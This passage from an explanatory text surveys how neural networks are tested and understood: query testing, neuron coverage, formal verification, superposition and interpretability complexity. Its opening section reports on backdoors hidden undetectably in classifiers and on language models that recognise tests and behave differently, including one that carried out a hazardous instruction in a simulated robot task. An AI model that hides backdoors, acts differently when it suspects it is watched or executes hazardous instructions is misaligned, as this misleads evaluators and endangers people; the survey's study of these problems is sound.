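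A frozen digit reader's output depends only on the image, so it gives the same output for the same image in testing and in use. Someone could still build a module to pass tests and misbehave later. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide behaviour in it that nobody can detect using only queries and a feasible amount of computing. The paper also proves that, for some simple training methods, even full access to the weights does not help.

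The theorem concerns deliberate concealment, and accidental faults may be much easier to find. But it means a buyer cannot rule out sabotage by the supplier just because tests found no faults.

Large language models raise a different difficulty, because a model may produce different outputs when its input looks like a test, even if nobody planned this. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, says that safety benchmarks rest on a "silent assumption" that behaviour under test reliably predicts behaviour in deployment. This assumption matters because, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), evaluations are the primary evidence for the industry's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *EvalDetectBench* also notes that a model may behave better than it would in deployment because of the test, or worse because actions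 in a simulation have no consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. The same study examined six models and found that a simple classifier could use their activations to tell test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance, though it may partly have been detecting differences in format. A tester who can only query a model cannot make this measurement.

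It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including controlling a simulated robot, and found that suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one run, the model's reasoning identified the environment as a simulated evaluation in which refusing might be correct, but the model carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. With one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of runs were unsafe when its written reasoning suggested that it might be in a test, and 39% when it did not. Suppose that the suspicion caused the whole difference and appeared in a fifth of the test runs. The unsafe rate would then be 36% in testing and 39% in use, an error of only 3 percentage points. If the suspicion appeared in nearly every test run, the error would be close to 15 points.

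### What queries do well

Query testing can be used even when nobody has a theory of how a module works. It also tests the whole system, including the parts around the module. Suppose the digit reader learned from black digits on white paper, and a new scanner delivers white digits on black. Someone studying the weights would find nothing wrong, but a few queries through the scanner would reveal the problem. Byun notes that tests designed without reference to a particular network can also be reused after retraining, while measurements based on its internals have to be repeated.

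Testers can also choose inputs deliberately instead of at random. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, made new test images by blending a small part of one class into an image of another, using a separate network trained to compress and rebuild images. The tested networks misclassified up to about 62% of these images, as much as four times the rate for the best competing method. The tester still has to check that each blended image belongs to its original class, for example that a 3 blended with a little of an 8 is still a 3.

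Other methods pick promising inputs from a large unlabelled collection, so that people label only those. In *DeepGD*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) looked for images that differ from one another and on which the network is uncertain. They measured uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared output probabilities. The score is about 0.04 if a network gives 98% to the digit 3 and 2% to the digit 8, and 0.5 if it gives 50% to each. Their method revealed more distinct faults than its competitors and far more than random selection. They call it black-box, but using output probabilities counts as grey-box access in the classification used here.

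Deeper access to the model can help further. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared each test input's activations in a late layer with those of the training examples. In 14 of 18 comparisons with 23 other methods, theirs was the best at ranking misclassified inputs ahead of the rest, and it was second-best in the other four.

Samples chosen to find failures give poor estimates of how common failures are. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared ways of choosing tasks for testing AI agents without access to their internals. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, random sampling with a budget of 100 tasks found failures on 27.4% of the tasks chosen. Choosing the tasks that another language model had judged hardest raised this to 53.0%. Using the second figure as the agents' overall failure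 rate would overstate that rate by a factor of nearly two.

The 3/n bound likewise applies only to a random sample. A clever search that finds no failures is surely more reassuring than a random one of the same size, but no simple formula converts its result into a failure rate. Asgari and colleagues found that spreading the tests over categories, such as code repository and task length, could improve the estimate. On SWE-bench Verified, this reduced the median error from 3.3 percentage points to 1.8, but on a set of competitive programming problems the error rose from 4.2 points to 13.8.

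## Coverage measures and formal proofs for neural networks

A tester who has a network's weights does not have to rely on sampling. Engineers already use a conventional program's internals to measure how much of the program their tests exercise, and to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set, which is called formal verification. Researchers have adapted both methods to neural networks. Formal verification has transferred better than coverage measurement, but only for properties that someone can write down.

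### Why branch coverage says little about a network

The code that runs a network does almost the same thing for every input. In each layer, it multiplies, adds and applies the activation function. ReLU involves a choice, but programmers usually write it as "take the larger of this number and zero", which leaves no branches for a coverage tool to count. A single pair of images can therefore exercise all the code of Version A of the digit adder. Another pair changes only the numbers passing through the code, and branch coverage does not measure those.

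*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) compared code coverage with neuron coverage in 15 networks, including digit readers, malware detectors and controllers for self-driving cars. Ten randomly picked inputs executed every line of each network's Python code but strongly activated at most 34% of its neurons.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input:

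neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* in at least one test) / (all neurons).

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute.

Suppose a network should return the absolute value of a number, so that 3 and −3 both give 3. It has three neurons, ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x − 5), and adds up their outputs. With a threshold of 0, three tests give these results:

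| Input | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | ReLU(x − 5) | Output | Correct output | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1/3 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 8 | 3/3 |

The third neuron should not be there. If no training example was above 5, gradient descent never corrected it. Neuron coverage works well here because it shows after two tests that one neuron has never been active, and an input that activates this neuron reveals the fault.

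As with ordinary code, full coverage can still miss a fault. Suppose we remove the third neuron and the specification also requires that the output never exceed 10. The inputs 3 and −2 now cover both remaining neurons and pass, but the network returns 20 for an input of 20.

Pei and colleagues also used neuron coverage to guide a search for new tests. Their tool starts with an image that several similar networks classify alike. It then follows gradients to alter the image until one network disagrees with the others, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. Disagreement serves as the oracle, so nobody has to label the new images. On a laptop, the tool found an average of one input per second that caused wrong behaviour. One driving network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guard rail, when the image was slightly darker. The tool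 cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share, and Knight and Leveson found that separately developed programs often fail on the same inputs.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the same input covers 67% of six neurons at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75. Coverage can also rise very quickly. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of the neurons, and adds that faulty behaviour in unusual cases still has to be found after that.

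### A criterion modelled on an aviation standard

DO-178C, a standard for software in aircraft, requires a stricter kind of coverage for the most critical code. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the heating should be on if the room is cold or someone has pressed an override button, provided that the window is closed. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

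| Test | Cold | Override | Window closed | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | on |
| 2 | no | no | yes | off |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | on |
| 4 | no | yes | no | off |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the temperature, tests 2 and 3 only in the override, and tests 3 and 4 only in the window. The heating changes within each pair, so the tests show that each condition independently affects it.

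*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) to neural networks. It treats a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. In its sign-sign coverage, two inputs cover a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers if both neurons switch on or off between one input and the other, while every other neuron in the earlier layer stays on or stays off. A neuron switches when its total before ReLU crosses zero. The paper's other three criteria replace one or both of the switches with a large enough change in value.

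Their worked example shows how loose the analogy with MC/DC is. One input gives three neurons totals of 0.4, 0 and −0.1, and another gives them −1, 2 and −1. Sun and colleagues count a total of exactly 0 as on, so only the first neuron switches. A neuron in the next layer, with weights 2, −7 and 1, goes from 0.8 to −14 and switches off, so it and the first neuron count as a covered pair. But if only the first neuron had changed, the later neuron's total would have fallen to 0, which still counts as on. The −14 comes entirely from the second neuron, which stayed on while its output rose from 0 to 2. In MC/DC, holding the other conditions fixed rules out their influence because each is simply true or false, but a neuron's output can change and affect the result even when its sign is held fixed.

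Sign-sign coverage is much harder to achieve than neuron coverage. One of the digit networks has 152 neurons in its three hidden layers, the layers between input and output, but 2,860 pairs of neurons in neighbouring hidden layers. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* describes testing ten digit networks first with images of 0 only, then with images of 0 and 1, and so on up to all ten digits. The zeros alone gave more than 90% neuron coverage in every network, so a tester could reach that level without trying any other digit. Sign-sign coverage started low and rose roughly in a straight line as digits were added, so it is a better measure of how varied a set of tests is.

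### Surprise, and who needs the weights

Surprise adequacy compares the activations a test produces with those the network produced on its training data. In one version, the tester finds the training image of the same class whose activations are closest to the test image's, then divides that distance by the distance from the training image to the nearest one of another class. For example, if a test image classified as a 7 is 2 away from the closest training 7, and that 7 is 8 away from the closest other digit, the surprise is 0.25. An odder 7 at a distance of 6 might score 0.75. Surprise coverage divides the range of scores into equal bins and reports the share that contain at least one test. With ten bins from 0 to 1, these two images would cover two bins, or 20%. According to Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, good tests should be surprising but still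 belong to the kind of data the network is meant for.

Like most coverage criteria, this measure requires activations but not weights. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers and classed 73.4% of the coverage criteria as grey-box, 13.9% as white-box and 12.7% as black-box. They reserve "white-box" for criteria that use weights or gradients, for example to work out which neurons contribute most to a decision. Neuron coverage counts as grey-box. Most structural coverage criteria therefore record which neurons are active but not how they are connected.

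The evidence also comes from a narrow range of networks. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, appears in 64 of the studies that Guo and colleagues surveyed. They found few criteria designed for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this with two standard algorithms for making adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They added a term to each algorithm that rewards it for activating more neurons. Using eight networks and many settings, they generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. They then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three desirable qualities for 64 combinations of network, algorithm and threshold.

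| Quality of the tests | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of the network's answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at the term's highest weight. In one experiment with digits, the altered images raised coverage by about 40%, but the network classified 45% of them as an 8. Eights activate many neurons, so making other digits look like an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

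Part of the fall from 65% to 35% is unsurprising, because a search with two goals usually does worse at each. The experiment is still a serious problem for anyone who uses neuron coverage as a target, as *DeepXplore* did. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making the measure the objective, though they do not call it useless.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests why coverage-guided tools found so many faults even though coverage is a poor guide. Adversarial examples turn up throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images are very sparse there. A tool that searches for adversarial examples will find them whether or not coverage guides it, so earlier studies were probably wrong to attribute the faults to coverage. Guo and colleagues likewise report that coverage often correlates weakly with errors. They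 consider it less effective than the network's own uncertainty for choosing which inputs to label.

Supporters of coverage reasonably reply that finding faults is the wrong standard. Sun and colleagues write that the ultimate aim is to measure how many of a network's functions the tests have exercised. Similarly, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that in ordinary software, a single test that reveals a bug usually has lower coverage than a large set of routine tests that all pass. They want test sets to include routine, borderline, unusual and adversarial inputs, and a set of only adversarial examples leaves out most of these.

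Kim and colleagues are nevertheless critical of NeuraL Coverage (NLC), one of the more sophisticated recent measures, proposed in 2023. NLC has no threshold. For a single neuron, it uses the variance of the outputs, which measures how spread out they are. If two tests give 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so coverage falls with more testing. NLC's designers suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, it rises from 25 to 62.5, but if 10 and −10 come first, it stays at 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

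The reply shows that coverage is still useful as a rough measure of variety, but neuron coverage is harder to act on than code coverage. When no test has reached the line `if window_open`, the tester knows what to do next because the line has a meaning. If neuron 57 has never been active, the tester can use gradients to find an input that activates it, but may have no idea whether that input matters. A coverage figure also puts no limit on the failure rate, unlike the 3/n bound for random tests.

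### Proving a property for every input

A proof covers a whole set of inputs at once. For a network that reads digits, a typical property is that a given image of a 7 is still read as a 7 as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Nobody could test every image in this set, because even if each of the 784 pixels could take only three values, there would be 3^784 images, a number with 375 digits.

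Interval bound propagation handles them all together by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The neuron from earlier has weights 2 and −3 and bias 1. If its first input lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its second between 0.4 and 0.6, the lowest possible total is 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.6 + 1 = 1, and the highest is 2 × 1.1 − 3 × 0.4 + 1 = 2. Both totals are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output always lies between 1 and 2. The next layer takes ranges like this one as its inputs. If the final range of scores for 7 lies entirely above the range for every other digit, the property is proved.

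The ranges are safe but often far too wide. Consider

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between 0 and 1.

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives bounds of −1 and 1 for y, although y is always 0. It treats the terms as independent, allowing one to be 1 while the other is 0, even though both come from the same x. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

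Case-splitting solves this by treating the on and off states of each ReLU separately. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x, so y = x − x = 0. If x could range from −1 to 1, there would be a second case for negative x, where y = 0 − 0 = 0.

An intermediate method gives tighter bounds than the interval method without any splitting. For x from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) is at least 0, at least x, and at most (x + 1)/2. From these three linear bounds, a tool can conclude that y lies between −0.5 and 0.5, a range half as wide as the interval result.

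Sun and colleagues explain in their earlier paper that once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the remaining problem is linear, and computers can solve it efficiently. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, a number with 91 digits. Modern tools therefore calculate bounds first, which often show whether a neuron is on or off for the whole set of inputs. They split the problem into on and off cases only for neurons that the bounds leave undecided, and calculate new bounds after each split. This can eliminate an enormous number of combinations at once, but the work still grows exponentially in the worst case.

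### From ACAS Xu to VNN-COMP

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement for a table of advice that took up more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. It takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

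In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues analysed these networks with Reluplex, a program that splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary. For 42 of the networks they proved that, within certain ranges of distance and speed, the network never gives "clear of conflict" as its best advice when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex also showed that another property was false by producing an input that violated it. Such a counterexample is as useful as a proof, because it gives the engineers a specific case to fix.

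At the time, a network of 300 neurons was large for an exact proof. Two years later, Sun and colleagues still described such methods as typically limited to a few hundred hidden neurons. Since 2020, research groups have compared their tools at VNN-COMP, an annual neural network verification competition. Each tool must prove that a network has a given property, or find a counterexample, within a time limit. The leading tools now solve the standard ACAS Xu problems, which often took Reluplex hours, in under two minutes each.

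The competition's problems have also become much larger and more varied. They have included vision transformers, controllers for physical systems, networks that help run power grids, and VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A network's size is only a rough guide to how hard a problem is. With a very small set of inputs, bounds alone may determine whether nearly every neuron is active, even in a huge network, but a slightly larger set can leave thousands of neurons undetermined. For image classifiers, most of the properties still concern small changes to a single image.

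Many of these proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results, and researchers have constructed inputs that exploit the difference to fool a "verified" network. The tools can have bugs too, so VNN-COMP heavily penalizes wrong answers.

### What nobody can specify

ACAS Xu suits formal proof because its inputs have meanings, so an engineer can express a condition such as "the other aircraft is straight ahead" as a range of angles. With images, nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian or the digit 7.

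Researchers get round this by starting from images that people have labelled. If a person says that an image shows a pedestrian, the property requires the network to give the same answer for every image within a set distance of it. This is worth proving because it rules out adversarial examples within that distance. But a photograph of someone else on another street differs from the labelled image by far more than that, so the proof does not cover it. Increasing the distance does not solve the problem, because the property would eventually cover images in which the pedestrian has disappeared.

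A stable network can also be useless. A digit reader that outputs 7 for every image is perfectly stable, and a tool could prove this for all possible images at once. Testers therefore have to check accuracy on labelled images as well as stability, and outside the proved regions they still have to rely on sampling.

A specification for part of a system can still be useful. Suppose a tester proves that the digit reader in Version B, the hybrid adder, returns 3 for every image close to a particular image of a 3, and 5 for every image close to a particular image of a 5. Since the addition rule is known to be correct, the whole system returns 8 for every pair of these images. Version A has no separate reader, so a proof for it must handle both images and the addition together.

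### Whether a proved module is understood

A proof lets us correctly predict a module's behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried, as understanding the module should. No amount of neuron coverage allows this. But the proof only lets us predict whether the proven property holds. Someone who knows that an ACAS Xu network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations may still not know whether it will advise a left or right turn.

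A proof by case-splitting also explains little about how the network works. It is easy to see why y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero, because the two terms are the same, but the proof for a real network may be a list of thousands of cases, each showing that some number stays below some limit. A computer can check the list without anyone learning what any neuron represents. If the engineers retrain the network, they need a new proof, and the old one gives them little insight to help find it. This is one reason some researchers turn learned controllers into decision trees before verifying them.

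Aviation regulators must decide what evidence to accept for modules that no one can fully specify. In 2024 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, issued guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the module will operate and to show that the training and test data represent those conditions. Developers should also estimate how well measured performance will carry over to new inputs, and check that small input changes do not cause large output changes. Formal proofs can help with that last check, and EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace have studied their use. EASA also calls for explanations suited to the system's users and for monitoring in service. In November 2025 it began consulting on more detailed specifications.

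## Why trained deep networks are hard to understand

A tester can estimate a network's failure rate, and sometimes prove a property of it, without learning how it works. Anyone with the weights could in principle learn this by examining them, but those who still call deep networks black boxes give several reasons why it is difficult. Some reasons apply to neural networks in general, and others only to networks trained in the usual way.

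### Training leaves no design document

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the mechanisms a model has learned after training.

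A network may fit its training examples in ways its developers never considered. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants more by skin texture than by shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them.

They also describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The transformer used a method based on sines and cosines, which amounts to treating each number as an angle. On a 12-hour dial, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is once round the circle plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. The identity

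cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

gives the cosine of the combined angle from the sines and cosines of the separate ones. Nobody had planned this, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

But they did understand it, so people can sometimes write the missing document later. Engineers do the same for old programs whose programmers have left. A decision tree learned from data has no design document either, yet a small one is easy to read. Without a document, somebody has to work out how the network works, but that doesn't explain why doing so is so hard.

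### Features spread over neurons and overlap

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a wheel in a photograph. A network would be much easier to understand if each neuron represented one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons in image networks do, but that this seems rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features.

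A neuron can respond to more than one feature even when the features do not overlap. Suppose one neuron's total is wheel + fur and another's is wheel − fur. Each neuron responds to both features, but half the sum of the two totals gives wheel and half the difference gives fur. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that this arrangement is only a rotation of one in which each neuron responds to a single feature. No information is lost, and a tester who finds the right rotation can recover the separate features.

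Superposition is more troublesome. Here a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of the features must overlap. In an example that Shi and colleagues give, a layer with two dimensions stores three features as vectors of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another. If the features are wheel, fur and lettering, the vectors could be

wheel = (1, 0), fur = (−0.5, 0.866), lettering = (−0.5, −0.866).

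The dot product of any two of the feature vectors is −0.5; for fur and lettering, it is 0.25 − 0.75. The layer adds the vectors of the features present. To read a feature back, the next layer takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's own vector and applies ReLU.

| Features present | Stored total | Dot products (wheel, fur, lettering) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
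| Wheel and fur | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The read-out is exact when one feature is present, but when two are present it gives the right features at half their strength. If the fur had a strength of only 0.4, its dot product would be 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which ReLU would set to zero. A photograph with all three features gives the same total as one with none, so no read-out could distinguish them.

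Such an arrangement can still be useful if features are rare. Suppose each of the three appears independently in 1% of photographs. Two or more then appear together in only about 0.03%, and the read-out is exact for all the others. A network that gave wheel and fur a dimension each and dropped lettering would be wrong on the 1% of photographs that contain lettering. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept only the two most important, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

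Overlapping features can still be told apart if few enough are active at once. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use the same three vectors for red, green and blue. A dark red and a medium salmon then have the same total, but the salmon contains all three primaries. If every colour mixes at most two primaries, each total corresponds to exactly one colour. For larger layers with well-spread directions, they prove that a ReLU read-out can identify every combination of active features, as long as the number of active features is at most on the order of the square root of the number of neurons. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, that is on the order of 100 features at once.

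These theorems assume that the reader knows each feature's direction. In a trained network, researchers have to estimate the directions from the activations, for example with sparse autoencoders, and they have no known correct directions to check their estimates against.

It is also uncertain how closely real networks resemble the toy ones. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses. The amount of superposition also depends partly on the developer's choices. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), changing the weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, changed how much the features overlapped.

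### Training blurs the borders between parts

Suppose someone replaces the addition rule in Version B of the digit adder with a second network and trains both networks together, using only the correct sums. Nothing in this training requires the digit reader to output 3 for an image of a 3. It might output every digit plus one, and the second network might learn to add its inputs and subtract two. Both networks would fail a component test, even though the whole system would give correct sums. Training all the layers together, which engineers call end-to-end training, rewards any change that reduces the final error, even one that spreads one job over several parts or mixes several jobs in one part.

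*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) tested whether the neurons in trained networks form separate groups. The study trained image classifiers, removed many of their connections and used a program to divide the neurons into four groups with as little connection between them as possible. The trained networks separated into groups better than chance would predict, but were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

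According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), a network can keep two functions apart even if no neuron belongs to only one of them, because each function can use its own combinations of neurons. Connections between neurons may therefore be the wrong place to look for separate functions. This resembles the rotated wheel and fur. The paper's method searches for such combinations and tests them by removing one and observing which function suffers. A tester could then examine the functions one at a time, but would first have to find the border between them, whereas the border in Version B is part of the design.

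Changes to training can also produce clearer borders. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes ways to encourage neurons to form groups, with little loss of accuracy in simple networks. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) divided networks into modules by adding a penalty during training. When the task combined several simpler functions, the modules learned those functions correctly except for their scale. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) made modules compete for inputs, and some came to respond to categories such as dogs or vehicles. The paper warns that designing a network with separate modules doesn't guarantee that each will have a meaningful role. Still, these results suggest that the borders are missing largely because of how developers usually train networks.

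### A faithful description may be too long

The on and off states used in case-splitting also give an exact description of a ReLU network, which lists every combination that can occur and the weighted sum the network computes in each. If a network has a single input number and one layer of 100 ReLU neurons, the list has at most 101 entries, few enough for a person to read. With the 784 pixels of the digit recogniser as inputs, it could have 2^100 entries, or about 10^30. The weights and biases are just as exact and far shorter than that list, but readers need another description because they cannot understand the weights and biases.

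A short summary of a network that reads handwritten digits, such as "it looks for loops and strokes", is easy to understand but doesn't predict which untidy 7s the network will misread. For some networks, no short description can be complete. A language model that can name the capitals of 190 countries has to store something for each one, because no rule derives Paris from France. A complete description of a model that has learned a million unrelated facts would therefore need about a million entries.

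Like a trained network, a large database is too long for anyone to read in full, but people can understand it because one short account of how the program looks things up covers every entry. Programmers divide large codebases into parts with names and interfaces, so an engineer can usually repair an operating system's printing code without understanding its networking code. Some people doubt that neural networks are special because large codebases are also too long for anyone to know in full, but length is a much bigger obstacle when a reader cannot divide the material into parts and learn them separately.

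### Some questions are hard to compute

Perhaps a person could have a computer answer particular questions about a network instead of reading all of it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how much computation such answers take for three types of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs: decision diagrams, which include decision trees; weighted sums with a threshold; and ReLU networks with hidden layers.

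| Question about one decision | Decision diagram | Weighted sum | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle it, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Do some k inputs settle it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

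"Fast" means that the time grows only moderately with the size of the model. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method finds one fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample instead. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. #P-complete problems require counting solutions.

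A weighted sum shows why some of these questions are easy. Suppose a bank approves a loan if 3a + 2b + c is at least 4, and an applicant has a 1 for all three inputs, which totals 6. A program can find the fewest changes that would reverse the decision by starting with the input that has the largest weight. Changing a to 0 lowers the total to 3, so one change is enough. In a network with middle layers, changing one input can switch neurons on or off and so alter the effect of the other inputs. The program can then no longer rank the inputs once and work down the list.

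ReLU networks are hard to analyse because they can represent any logic circuit. For inputs of 0 or 1, a neuron with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1 computes AND, since it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. A neuron with weight −1 and bias 1 computes NOT. Any logic circuit can be built from these two, so some ReLU networks encode very hard logic problems. With some extra assumptions, Barceló and colleagues also show that the question about changing k inputs is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for similar ones with 6.

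*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic. Its underlying idea is that a model counts as interpretable if a computer can efficiently work out an explanation.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied questions about a network's neurons rather than its inputs. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour. Finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the output for one input is NP-complete. If the circuit must match the network on all inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Limiting the number of layers or accepting an approximately smallest circuit doesn't remove the difficulty.

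It is easier to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without, if the circuit does not also have to be small. One way is to remove neurons one by one until the output changes, then put the last one back. This takes at most one run of the network per neuron, but the circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method works in much this way. They think this helps explain why such methods often find circuits that are larger than necessary, or that match the network on the test inputs but fail on others.

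All of these results concern the worst case. If the usual assumptions about these complexity classes are right, no method is fast for every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy to analyse. Proving properties of ReLU networks is also NP-complete in general, yet current tools do it quickly for ACAS Xu. For the NP-complete questions about circuits, researchers may be able to adopt the programs that engineers already use on large logic problems.

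Computational hardness is also an imperfect measure of what people can understand. Finding the fewest inputs that settle a decision is NP-complete even for decision trees, which most people consider readable. The same problem can be solved quickly for a weighted sum, even an unreadable one like the flat-price formula with anonymous codes. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge using computing time as a stand-in for a human judgement.

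Trained networks might be more regular than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility and write that their findings "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. But they think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods give uneven results.

### Several explanations can fit the same network

Even a successful search may find more than one answer. Suppose a network should say whether two inputs, a and b, differ, where each is 0 or 1. It has four neurons:

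p = ReLU(a − b), q = ReLU(b − a), r = ReLU(a + b), s = ReLU(a + b − 1).

The network computes p + q + r − 2s and answers "different" if the result is above 0.5.

| a, b | p + q | r − 2s | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | different |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | different |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |

Two researchers each find a circuit that matches the network perfectly, but they explain the network differently. One isolates p and q, finds that they give the right answer for every input, and concludes that the network checks whether either number exceeds the other. The other isolates r and s, which also give the right answer every time, and concludes that the network counts the ones and then corrects for the case of two.

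Further experiments can test whether p and q are the whole mechanism. If they were, removing them would break the network, but it still works using r and s. Shi and colleagues reserve their highest grade of evidence for explanations that predict the results of such changes without having been based on those results. By this standard, each researcher has found only half of the mechanism.

Even then, the neuron p could mean either "a is on and b is off" or "the amount by which a exceeds b". The two descriptions always agree when the inputs are 0 and 1, so a tester who only wants to predict the answers can use either. But an engineer who later gives the network an input of 0.7 needs to know that p is a subtraction.

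None of this is unique to neural networks, since a programmer could also put two methods of comparing a and b in the same program. But programmers usually avoid doing the same job twice or explain why in a comment, while ordinary training doesn't reliably avoid duplication and leaves no comments.

### How far the successes go

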